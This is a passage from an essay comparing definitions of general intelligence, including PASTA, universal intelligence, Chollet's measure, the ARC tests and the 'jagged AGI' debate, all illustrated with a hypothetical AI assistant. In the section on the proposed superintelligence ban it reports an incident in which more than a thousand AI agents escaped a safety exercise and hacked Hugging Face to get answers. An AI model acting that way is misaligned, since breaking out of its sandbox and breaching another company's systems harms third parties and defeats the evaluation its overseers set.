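Other definitions are based on AI's effects on the world. In 2021 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed the term PASTA, or "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", for AI that can do essentially everything people now do to speed up science and technology. Karnofsky argued that a shortage of human minds limits progress, and that AI that supplied the missing work could make this the most important century in history. He thought something narrower than general intelligence might be enough,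 and that PASTA could be a collection of systems.

The example assistant is not PASTA. It could give scientists more time by handling their mail and travel, but the gain would be small. If a share a of the work in a laboratory becomes instant and the rest takes as long as before, research speeds up by a factor of:

1 / (1 − a)

If the assistant took over paperwork that fills 10% of everyone's time, research would go about 1.11 times as fast. AI would have to take over half the work to double the speed of research, and 90% to make it ten times as fast.

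Newsroom America mentions a METR study suggesting that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. Nothing comparable has happened to executive assistants. AI can therefore change the world a great deal before it can do an executive assistant's job, which supports Karnofsky's view that its effects need not depend on generality.

But PASTA may be broader than it sounds. Scientists also choose which questions to pursue, persuade funders, order equipment and settle disputes over sharing it. If AI does everything else, these tasks will limit the speed of research, as the formula implies. Automating them too would require much of the judgement that executives want from an assistant. AI could probably transform some fields, especially mathematics, without that judgement, but automating all of science would require a far broader range of skills.

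### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Lawmakers have also proposed a legal definition based on what AI might do. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23, 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Congress has not passed the bill, which would ban superintelligence and any system with a "precursor" trait, meaning any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six such traits, and a system needs only one to be banned, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article in a libertarian magazine.

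The first trait is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly speed it up. The example assistant's five duties do not give it that capacity, since saving AI researchers some paperwork would hardly speed up their research greatly. But its scores of 0.95 on mathematics and on-the-spot reasoning make the answer less certain, because an AI with those scores might well be able to run experiments if asked. The trait concerns what a system can do, so the assistant could have it even if its owner never uses it for research.

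Another trait is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that when Sanders announced the plan, he cited an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped from a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face to find answers for their assignment. The example assistant's profile doesn't show whether it could do this. If it runs on a general-purpose model, as Dots does, the answer probably depends on that model and on whether its developer has removed the ability.

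The assistant may fall under the ban even without a precursor trait. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that somebody could easily modify to do so. The assistant scores 0.95 on eight of ten broad abilities. A prosecutor could argue that 0.95 is close enough to count as a match and that eight abilities are a broad range. A defence lawyer could reply that 0.95 is less than 1, and that an AI unable to remember last week does not match human performance.

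The bill sets an unusually low bar for superintelligence. Ngo typically uses the word for AI that could outperform all eight billion people working together for a year. The bill's definition is closer to common definitions of AGI, and in one respect easier to meet than the one in OpenAI's charter, which requires AI to outperform people at most valuable work. The example assistant clearly fails the charter's test unless its skills carry over to a huge number of other jobs. Under the bill, its developer could face up to 20 years in prison for building a superintelligence.

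## Definitions that measure learning

Definitions based on jobs depend on what an AI system can do now. Some researchers think general intelligence is the ability to acquire new skills, so no list of present skills can show whether a system has it. An assistant who rebooks a stranded director in five minutes may have done it a hundred times before. If her travel agency switches to software she has never seen and she masters it by lunch, that is better evidence of intelligence.

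Legg and Hutter (2007) raise the same issue in *Universal Intelligence* by asking whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child learns quickly but makes mistakes that an adult would avoid. They argue that solving a hard problem immediately depends on experience, and that solving it eventually may take only the patience to try a vast number of answers. On their account, intelligence is the ability to adapt as quickly as the problem allows.

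### Universal intelligence

Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Hutter start from an informal definition of intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment is anything that responds to an agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a chess game that pays 1 for a win. Their formula turns this into a single number:

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) V_μ^π

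| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | The agent, a rule that chooses each action from everything that has happened so far |
| Υ(π) | The agent's universal intelligence |
| μ | One environment |
| Σ_μ | Add up the results for all environments that a computer program could describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1 |
| K(μ) | The length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment |
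| 2^(−K(μ)) | The environment's weight in the sum |
| V_μ^π | The total reward that the agent collects in that environment, on average |

The limit on total reward avoids a single rule for how much early success matters. Suppose one assistant does 90% of her work correctly from the first day, while another gets 20% right for 80 days and everything right after that. If each day's work is worth one point, the first leads by 90 to 36 after 100 days, but the second leads by 936 to 900 after 1,000. In Legg and Hutter's definition, the weight of early success depends on whether each environment gives its limited reward early or late.

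An environment's weight halves with every extra bit in its description. An environment described in 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024, and one described in 1,000 bits has a weight of about 10⁻³⁰¹. A perfect score in the second therefore adds far less to the total than a very poor score in the first.

Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence favours breadth over depth. Deep Blue plays superb chess, but chess is only one fairly complex environment, and the program collects little reward in others. Legg and Hutter compare it with a crude learner that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation, follows the table 90% of the time and otherwise acts at random. This learner would lose badly to Deep Blue at chess, but its universal intelligence is higher because it can exploit simple patterns in almost any environment.

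But breadth here means breadth across simple environments, which is not what an employer means by breadth. A program that described a real office would be enormously long, so doing an executive assistant's job perfectly would add almost nothing to the example assistant's score. The job could matter only as indirect evidence, if a system had to be a good general learner to do it.

Legg and Hutter justify the weights with Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. A complicated polynomial also fits those four numbers and gives 58, but 58 would be a wrong answer on an intelligence test. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to judge intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. The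 objection is serious because the razor is a rule for choosing between explanations, which does not imply that simple environments matter more. Without some such rule, though, the sum has no obvious weights, since nobody can give infinitely many environments equal shares of a finite total.

Nobody can calculate the sum exactly. To be certain that a program is the shortest description of an environment, we would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those run forever, and no general method can identify them all in advance. Legg and Hutter suggest estimating the sum by generating random programs and testing the agent on each. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) takes up the problem and acknowledges that turning the definition into a practical test is not straightforward.

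Program lengths also depend on the programming language. In a language with a one-letter command for chess, chess would be a simple environment and Deep Blue's score would jump. Legg and Hutter expect the choice between simple languages to matter little for highly intelligent systems, but they admit they have no elegant solution. They also don't know how people would score. Much of the brain processes information from human senses, and that processing would help little in an arbitrary environment.

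### Chollet's measure

Universal intelligence gives a system full credit for knowledge that its developers built in. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, counts that knowledge against it. A developer can obtain almost any particular skill with enough built-in rules or enough training data, so the skill alone reveals little about what the system could learn next. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill. In simplified form, his measure is:

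intelligence = average over tasks of (skill gained × difficulty) / (prior knowledge + experience)

Prior knowledge is the useful information the system has before it starts to practise, and experience is the useful information it gets from practice. Difficulty here means how far the final test differs from the practice. An assistant who has booked 50 flights to Paris barely has to generalise to book one to Lyon, but she has to generalise much more to organise a conference.

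*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, is favorable to Chollet's definition but questions whether learning efficiency covers everything people mean by intelligence. An assistant close to retirement may need longer than a trainee to learn new expenses software, yet everyone asks her how to handle the chairman. Chollet would call her ability to handle him a skill, which her intelligence produced over many years. Most people would probably call it intelligence too. His definition is more useful than the everyday one for predicting how she would do in a job unlike any she has had.

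### The ARC tests

Chollet's paper also introduced the first ARC test. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out what changes the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply the same change to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2 is a harder version. ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize (2026) launched in March, uses turn-based games with no instructions and no stated rules or goal. The player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning, then use that knowledge on harder levels.

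The best AI models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 at its launch. By late November they had almost saturated the whole ARC-AGI series, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. The last column, from Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives scores under the standard setup, where a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, best setup | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup |
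|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 98.5% | 91.3% | 97.5% | 49.8% |

The score for ARC-AGI-3 depends on how many actions a player needs, compared with people seeing the game for the first time. A score of 100% means finishing every level in no more actions than the human baseline, which is the median for the people who finished that level. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public to set the baseline and did not select them for skill at puzzles.

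A typical person would not necessarily score 100%, even though people can solve every game. The baseline is the median number of actions among people who finished a level, so it leaves out anyone who gave up, and half of those who finished needed at least that many actions. ARC Prize originally compared players with the second-best person on each level. It dropped this rule partly because an unlucky early choice could ruin a good player's score, according to its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*.

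ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model, with its reasoning preserved between moves, used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels and about 52% fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games.

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. It still does not call Astra AGI, because the games have fixed rules and clear endings. In June, *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* had made a similar objection to the whole series, suggesting that the tests might measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. ARC Prize plans a fourth test, on creating new ideas, for early 2027. It had already warned at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI, though adding a test may look like changing the standard after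 AI has met it.

Chollet also divides by both prior knowledge and experience, but counting actions measures only a player's experience of the game. Astra's training gave it far more text and code than anyone could read. The designers try to limit this advantage by building games that need only basic knowledge. Even so, the result shows only that Astra learns new games efficiently given what it already knows. That qualification may not matter to an employer, who would be getting the trained model, but it matters for predicting how Astra would do in a field where its training helps less.

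Players of the games also find out about most mistakes immediately, while an assistant who offends an investor may write to him several more times in the same tone before she realizes it.

### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) agree with Chollet about learning but deny that people are truly general. The four researchers include Yann LeCun, a prominent critic of the idea that language models will lead to humanlike intelligence. They argue that evolution made people good at the things that helped them survive, such as moving around and understanding what they see, and that people feel general because they cannot see their own blind spots. Many regard Magnus Carlsen as the best chess player in history, yet it is no longer particularly hard to write a program that beats him.

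Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. He thinks a human brain could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Elon Musk agreed. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have limited time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

The reply is correct, but it sets a standard that nothing could meet. In ordinary use, "general" is a relative term. A family doctor is a generalist compared with a heart surgeon, even though neither can navigate by echolocation. Human intelligence can be general in this sense even if people are very bad at most problems that can be described mathematically.

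Goldfeder and colleagues reject the main existing definitions of AGI as inconsistent, unachievable or impossible to assess. They call Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence unachievable, citing the "no free lunch" theorem, which proves that no method beats any other when averaged equally over all possible problems. But Legg and Hutter do not weight environments equally, so the theorem doesn't show that their definition is unachievable. A measure can also be useful even if nothing can reach its maximum. Goldfeder and colleagues also criticize Legg and Hutter for valuing ability over adaptability, though Legg and Hutter describe intelligence as adapting and learning quickly.

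Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). Such a system could adapt to outperform people at any task they can do, and could also learn useful tasks that people cannot do. Goldfeder and colleagues measure progress towards SAI by how fast a system learns. They leave "useful" undefined, but suggest that economic value or public agreement might determine which tasks count.

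The example assistant is not SAI. SAI must be able to surpass people, but the assistant does its five duties only about as well as an experienced person, and nothing in its profile shows that it could learn to surpass people at everything. However, its uneven profile would not disqualify it. A score of 0.30 for visual reasoning would be acceptable if a few days of practice could raise it above the human level. If no amount of practice could raise the score, the assistant could never surpass an architect and would fail.

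Whether the assistant qualifies also depends on who does the learning. If the executive sends floor plans to the developer, and 40 engineers spend a month retraining the assistant, it has acquired a skill. But the time this took reflects the engineers' ability at least as much as the assistant's. Goldfeder and colleagues do not specify whether such help counts.

They would not regard the assistant's narrowness as a defect, because they recommend building specialists. They expect a system that tries to both predict protein shapes and fold laundry to lose to a specialist at each. So far, AlphaFold, a protein specialist, supports this view, but GPT-6 Astra is some evidence against it because it handles both office letters and research mathematics.

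### Ten thousand cases or twenty

Suppose two systems do the five duties equally well, but one needed 10,000 worked cases to learn each duty, such as diary clashes with their correct solutions, and the other needed only 20. The office cannot tell them apart by their work, and firms that buy either one stop hiring assistants.

On Chollet's measure they may be very different. Assume that they started with the same prior knowledge, and that we can express it as a number of cases (Chollet uses units of information). Their skill and the difficulty of the duties are equal, so only the bottom of the fraction differs:

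| Prior knowledge, in cases | Quick learner's score divided by slow learner's |
|---|---|
| 0 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 11 |
| 10,000 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 1.1 |

The gap shrinks as both systems' prior knowledge grows, because the cases become a small part of what each system needed. It can also vanish if the quick learner knew more at the start. If its earlier training had included the equivalent of 9,980 more relevant cases, the two would be equally intelligent on this measure, and the figure of 20 cases would understate the experience it needed.

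Moving both systems to bookkeeping would help show which explanation is right. Suppose the firm produces 20 bookkeeping cases a day. If the quick learner again needs 20 cases, it can do the job after one day, while the slow learner needs 500 working days, or about two years. But if the quick learner now needs 5,000 cases, its speed in the first job probably came from knowing a lot about letters and diaries.

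| Definition | The two systems in their present job | What to expect in bookkeeping |
|---|---|---|
| Share of jobs | Equal | No difference, unless their existing skills carry over differently |
| Ten-ability score | Close, with a possible lead for the quick learner on adaptation and memory | A small difference at most |
| DeepMind's levels | Equal on the five duties | A difference only if the examiner tested learning |
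| Universal intelligence | Quick learner higher, if it also learns quickly elsewhere | Quick learner succeeds sooner |
| Chollet's measure | Quick learner higher, unless it knew more at the start | Quick learner needs far fewer cases |
| SAI | Whichever takes less time to learn | Depends on how fast the cases arrive |

The last two rows can give different results. If a developer can generate 10,000 realistic invoices in an hour, the slow learner may be ready within a few hours. It would then have learned quickly but still be inefficient by Chollet's measure. That would be good enough for much of bookkeeping, where a program can check whether the accounts balance. It wouldn't work for learning how one particular investor reacts to bad news, because nobody can generate 10,000 reliable examples of that.

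### A system that already knows every common job

An employer might object that learning doesn't matter if the system arrives with all the skills she needs. A large company might be able to train even a slow learner in all those skills beforehand. If each of the 800-odd occupations on the official American list had 23 tasks, as the executive assistant's does, and each task needed 10,000 worked cases, the company would need about 184 million cases. The system could then do every common job despite learning slowly.

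Such a system would be very useful and would satisfy many definitions based on jobs, but it would struggle when a job changed. Legg and Hutter point out that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it. Office work changes whenever a firm buys new software or gets a new chief executive. The developer could retrain the system each time, but the firm would then still depend on someone else's ability to learn.

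Even a job that never changes requires some knowledge that no developer could have collected in advance. Training can cover how executives generally like their travel arranged, but not that a particular executive says "fine" when she means "no". An assistant who handles 40 tasks a day completes about 10,000 in a working year. A system that needs 10,000 examples to learn one such habit would therefore take a full year to learn it, even if every task provided an example.

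The objection therefore works for standard tasks, where present skill is all the employer needs, and fails for posts that depend on particular people.

### Whether notes count as learning

The example assistant has a memory score of 0.10 but keeps a file of notes. *A Definition of AGI* would treat the file as a workaround for a missing ability. The two formal measures are more favorable to the assistant. Legg and Hutter's agent chooses its actions based on everything that has happened so far, and they place no limits on how it works internally. Chollet's measure compares the skill a system reaches with the information it needed, so it should not matter whether the skill is stored in the model's weights or in a file. If the developer wrote the file in advance, though, it would count as prior knowledge.

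The ARC games provide some evidence that notes can support real learning. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that learn each game only through their context window and their own files. They record confirmed rules, failed guesses, and short programs worth reusing. Nobody trained the model's weights on the test games, yet the system scored 75.6% on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard, using an open model on a single graphics card.

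Poor record-keeping can also make a capable model look unable to learn. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in July, which The Decoder attributes to a test setup that discarded its reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the tripling to keeping that reasoning and condensing older material. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues went further and had the model write each game's rules as a program, then test the program against what happened in the game. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13% to 95% with the same weights. They reran games with weak results and kept the better score, which inflates the result but is very unlikely to explain most of the gain.

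All this learning takes place within one game, where the rules stay the same and a player can write them down exactly. An assistant's notes have to remain useful for years, even as people change their minds and the file grows too long to read before every email.

An easy test could show whether the example assistant's notes amount to learning. An evaluator could have it organise one office move, then a second with its notes and a third without them, and count how often somebody has to correct it each time. If it needs 30 corrections the first time, 12 the second and 30 again the third, the notes work as memory does in a person. The test would be more useful if the second move were a different kind of job, such as relocating a laboratory. Notes that help only when the removal firm is the same are just a record of contact details, but if they also help with the laboratory, the assistant has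 learned something about moving.

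## The argument that general intelligence is already here

Each definition so far sets a standard and then measures AI against it. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, start from people instead. Their article appeared in Nature in February. It asks what everyone already accepts as proof of general intelligence in a person, and concludes that language models have supplied it. The argument has four steps:

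1. General intelligence means enough breadth and enough depth. Breadth covers domains such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and depth means strong performance in them. Clear cases, such as people, fix how much is enough.
2. It does not require perfection or mastery of every field, since no person has either. It does not require a humanlike design.
3. People judge one another's intelligence by behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside anyone's head. They should judge machines in the same way.
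4. By that standard, current models have enough breadth and depth.

Johnson, who described the article for the University of California, explains that the evidence comes in tiers. The lowest tier is basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a March 2025 experiment, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans. The expert tier includes gold medals at olympiads and PhD-level problem-solving in several fields. The top tier is revolutionary discoveries, which the article does not require because so few people make any. AI has since gained some claim to that tier too through the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, although Alpöge guided the work.

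Stronger evidence of high-level performance does not make the example assistant any better with a floor plan, and the argument is weakest on how much breadth is enough. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports that the article accepts that any exact threshold is arbitrary, but says people can recognise clear cases without one. A pocket calculator clearly lacks general intelligence, while an ordinary adult has it. The example assistant is somewhere in between. Chen and colleagues would probably class it with the adult, because it does well in most of the domains they list.

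They also assume that people have general intelligence. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, in a comment at Daily Nous, considered this assumption the important step in the argument. Gopnik, the Berkeley psychologist, denies that people have general intelligence. If she is right, neither the example assistant nor the woman it replaced has it.

### Objections and answers

The article answers a series of objections, including these:

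| Objection | Answer |
|---|---|
| Models have no internal picture of the world | They need only be able to predict what would happen if circumstances were different |
| They have no body | People would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio |
| They do not set their own goals | The oracle at Delphi answered only when asked, and an oracle that was always right would be intelligent |
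| They make things up | People have false memories and biases, and newer models do it less |
| They need far more examples than a child | A chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who took a single year |

Another objection is that models are "stochastic parrots", which recombine patterns from their training data and so must fail at anything truly new. The new proofs that models produced in 2026 are hard to reconcile with that prediction. A critic could say that these proofs only fill gaps between things the models had seen. But a commenter at Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) pointed out that it is hard to say what counts as a gap in data this complex, because almost any new input differs from all the old ones in some respect. Another commenter thought that models only fill gaps, but that people mostly do the same, even in science.

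The answer about the chess masters equates intelligence with the skill a system ends up with. On that view, a system that needed 10,000 cases to learn an assistant's duties is as intelligent as one that learned them equally well from 20. Under Chollet's definition, the second system is more intelligent if both started with the same knowledge. The two sides could therefore agree on everything either system will do and still disagree about whether one is more intelligent.

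Daniel Story raised a more serious problem with the answer about bodies at Daily Nous. The article starts from the common definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, then calls it biased towards humans to require the tasks that involve movement. If those tasks can be excluded, the ones that involve floor plans could be excluded for the example assistant. Without a rule for what a system may leave out, people can define "enough breadth" to fit any system that has been built.

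The example of an oracle, which only answers questions, is a good reply to the claim that intelligence requires initiative, but an oracle would make a poor executive assistant. It would know about an airline strike but mention it only if the executive asked. So a system could be generally intelligent in the article's sense and still be unable to do the job.

### Whether behaviour is enough

The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also commenting at Daily Nous, attacked the step from behaviour to intelligence. He imagined an enormous table that lists a suitable reply to every possible message. It would pass any typed test, yet nobody would call it intelligent. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the number of possible 100-word messages is:

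10,000¹⁰⁰ = 10⁴⁰⁰

The observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so nobody could build the table. Maudlin replies that its size doesn't matter, because one imaginable case is enough to refute a definition. He is right about definitions, but Chen and colleagues mostly use behaviour as evidence, and evidence only has to be reliable for systems people actually meet.

Maudlin also argues that humanlike writing is weaker evidence of intelligence when it comes from a language model, because developers trained the model on human writing. A shopper can usually recognise fruit at a glance, but a glance is not enough if she knows that someone has been stocking the shelves with imitations. This is a fair point about conversation, but it has less force where the result can be checked, as when a computer verifies a proof or a director boards a plane with the ticket the AI booked.

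Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, makes a more sweeping objection. He compares the article's definition to defining gold as a yellow metal, which would include pyrite. In his view, intelligence is the ability to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one to another, and computers can only simulate it. He would therefore deny that the example assistant was intelligent even if it scored 1 on all ten abilities, so his objection does not help decide how much a weak ability matters.

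Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus give unevenness much more weight in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They say AGI originally meant flexible, reliable competence in unfamiliar conditions, and that the Nature article weakens this to good results on tests. They describe a study in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often matched. But when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models tended to give confident ratings.

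The same difference could be expensive in an office. If a supplier emails that its bank details have changed, two assistants might both think the message is probably genuine, but only the one who notices her doubt will phone to check. Quattrociocchi and colleagues are less convincing on mathematics. They dismiss AI's solutions to some of Erdős's problems as rapid recombination of known techniques. They add that some of those problems were merely obscure, but that objection would not apply to the Riemann hypothesis.

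### What human limits excuse

Duraisamy, in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence *is* here*, draws attention to a question in the Nature article about which human should be the standard if AGI must do almost everything a human can do. No individual matches the best experts in every field. According to the article, nobody expects a physicist to match Einstein. Some forum writers go further and argue that any definition of general intelligence that excludes most people must be wrong, because people are the standard examples of it.

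Other forum writers reply that this ignores the history of the term. For years, people used "AGI" in warnings about machines that could transform or destroy the world, and an average person can do neither. Most of the impressive things humanity does are beyond most humans. On this view, AGI must be able to do what people can do collectively. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) traces a similar idea to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who compares machines with "the combined intellectual capability of all of humanity" as well as with individuals.

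The collective standard suits a warning about superintelligence better than a definition of general intelligence, since it would mean that no person has ever been generally intelligent. But the argument from human limits is weaker than it seems. Suppose there are 100 kinds of task, and everyone can do 50 of them, such as remembering a conversation from last week. The other 50 are specialities, and each person has mastered ten. A machine that can do all 50 specialities but only 30 of the common tasks can do 80 in total, compared with 60 for each person, yet it can't do 20 tasks that everyone can.

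| | Common tasks | Specialities | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| The machine | 30 | 50 | 80 |

The example assistant can do more than anyone alive, yet it fails at 20 things that everyone can do. Missing some specialities shouldn't disqualify a system from general intelligence, because every person lacks most of them. But that reasoning doesn't excuse the assistant's failures, which are at things nearly everyone can do.

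Todd bases much of his argument that AGI isn't here yet on such failures. In early 2026, he judged that almost anyone could still beat AI at running a project for more than a few days, learning from more than about a week's experience, and dealing with swindlers. Some of his examples are now out of date. For instance, he wrote that models often failed at simple web navigation, but Dots now pursue refunds through shops' websites.

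His economic argument has held up better. Under OpenAI's definition, an employer would have to prefer an AI to a person for almost any job. No system is close to that, including the example assistant, which replaces workers in only one small occupation. Chen and colleagues would not accept this test because, as Johnson reports, they regard profitability as something general intelligence may produce, rather than part of what it is. By the same reasoning, they could not count the assistant's success in the job market as evidence of general intelligence.

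People often reply to Todd that the models already have the raw intelligence and lack only the right surrounding software, such as memory files and checking routines. Todd answers that some of the models' weaknesses look like gaps in raw skill. He adds that AGI doesn't exist yet if the software it needs hasn't been built.

Later results suggest that the reply is stronger for some abilities than for others. Better record-keeping was enough to greatly improve one model's results on the ARC-AGI-3 games, so software can compensate for much of a model's poor memory. Vision looks more like a gap in raw skill, because extra reasoning barely improved performance on Kelly and colleagues' easy questions. That gap isn't necessarily permanent. A commenter at Leiter Reports who works on computer vision suspected that developers had trained the visual parts of their models separately and attached them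 afterwards, and called this an engineering problem that money could fix.

The example assistant has one weakness of each kind. Its notes make up for much of its poor memory, at least for the five duties, but nothing in its software helps it picture twelve chairs round a table.

### "Jagged AGI"

Ethan Mollick proposed a middle position in April 2025, when the leading models included OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5. In the passage Willison quotes, Mollick says he doesn't know whether these models are AGI but thinks they can credibly be seen as "Jagged AGI", meaning that they are superhuman in enough areas to change how people work and live, but unreliable enough that it often takes human expertise to find out where they work. He excludes calculators, which are also superhuman at some things and useless at others, because the models, unlike them, can do a wide range of intellectual tasks,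 including ones they were not specifically trained for.

The example assistant fits the first feature well, since it has changed whom firms hire. Whether it fits the second depends on how long the firm has had it. In the first month, somebody has to discover that it can't read floor plans. After that, the office manager can give seating plans to a person, because a consistent weakness is easy to avoid. The label fits current models better than it fits the assistant, because their failures are harder to predict.

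Mollick's phrase "jagged AGI" allows people to acknowledge a system's range without hiding its failures, but it doesn't specify how many failures are too many. OODA Loop reproduces his complaint that nobody agrees whether AGI should match experts or average people, or how many tasks it must master and which kinds, and the phrase doesn't settle those questions either.

The philosopher Susan Schneider describes a similar category, "savant systems", which far exceed people at some things and fall far below them at others. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) report her warning that anyone who expects AI to become just like us before it becomes superintelligent may be caught off guard. An uneven system might never go through a stage of resembling a person.

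### A person with the same profile, and a thousand copies

A woman with the example assistant's profile would read, write and calculate almost as well as a highly proficient adult, but she would be hopeless with floor plans and would forget nearly everything that happened last week. Most people would say she had a serious memory disorder, as Henry Molaison did, but few would say she lacked general intelligence. If the same standard applies to machines, as the Nature article argues, the assistant has general intelligence too.

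But this judgement rests partly on what people know about other humans. Anyone who meets the woman will assume she can tell when a visitor is offended, because people who write as well as she does usually can. The assistant's profile does not justify the same assumption about the assistant, because it hardly covers social skills.

The woman also could not do the job without a lot of help, while the assistant has put human assistants out of work. Its advantage comes from things she cannot do, such as searching ten thousand pages of notes in less time than she takes to read one. A commenter at Leiter Reports objected that AI has data, memory and computing power that no person has, so matching one person is a low bar. He suggested comparing a machine with a person who uses the same energy and space. But that would measure efficiency, and an assistant that uses a lot of electricity can translate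 a letter as well as one that uses little.

Copying is a better reason to doubt the comparison with one person, because a firm that owns one AI assistant can run a thousand copies of it. Another commenter at Leiter Reports asked what "it" refers to when we ask whether it is intelligent, since nothing in nature separates one user's conversation with a model from another's. "It" could be a single copy, a thousand copies, or the model they all run on.

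A thousand copies can do far more work than one, but they do not have the range of a thousand people. Suppose that each of ten colleagues has a 20% chance of knowing how to solve an unusual problem, and that what one knows is independent of what the others know. The chance that at least one of them can solve it is:

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

Ten identical copies all know the answer or all lack it, so the chance that they know it stays close to 20%. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026) make a related argument about people in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*. They say human intelligence is mainly collective, and that groups can outperform their best members when those members have different perspectives and coordinate well. They conclude that comparing AI with an individual is a mistake.

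But copies have an advantage over human colleagues. If one copy learns on Monday that an investor hates phone calls, it can write this in a shared file, and every other copy can act on it that afternoon. Comparing the assistant with one person is therefore fair for deciding what kinds of task it can do, since none of its copies can read the floor plan, but badly misleading for predicting how many jobs it will affect.

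### Generality relative to a mix of tasks

Several writers think the question has no answer until somebody chooses the tasks. *The Relativity of AGI* defines a system's generality mathematically as its average performance on tasks drawn from a distribution, meaning a list of possible tasks with a probability for each. Under this definition, the same system can gain or lose the status of AGI if the distribution changes.

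The example assistant shows how this works. Treat its ability scores as its performance on tasks, leave memory aside, and let v be the share of tasks that need visual reasoning. Its average is then:

0.95 × (1 − v) + 0.30 × v = 0.95 − 0.65v

If the pass mark is 0.90, the verdict depends on the office:

| Office | Share of visual tasks | Average | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law firm | 2% | 0.94 | Yes |
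| Events company | 10% | 0.89 | No |
| Architects | 40% | 0.69 | No |

The paper's proof that generality is relative uses a much more extreme case. One world contains only a task the system does well, and another contains only a task it does badly, so the system passes in the first and fails in the second. But nobody would test generality with a single task. By that method, AlphaGo could pass as general in a world where the only task is Go. The proof shows that the verdict can change, but it doesn't show that the verdict changes between any two mixes of tasks that a sensible person might choose.

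*The Relativity of AGI* also claims that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can destroy generality. Its theorem is weaker, because it covers only changes larger than the failure rate the definition allows. Suppose an office accepts failure on 5% of tasks, and the assistant fails on 1%. Even if the assistant failed on every floor plan, new floor plans would have to replace about 4% of its work, still a small share, before it exceeded the limit.

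A more useful result from the paper is that if a system has to do well under every possible mix of tasks, its score is its score on its worst task, since one mix contains only that task. A definition of AGI that doesn't depend on the choice of tasks therefore has to judge a system by its worst task, and the example assistant fails by that standard.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel reach a similar view without the mathematics. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in different environments, and argue that there are too many goals and environments to weigh against each other without being arbitrary. People, too, do badly in most environments, such as the deep sea. They would therefore abandon the categories of narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence. In their view, a bizarre mistake does not by itself show that a system lacks general intelligence, just as optical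 illusions do not show that people lack it. Nor does a high IQ test score show that a system has it.

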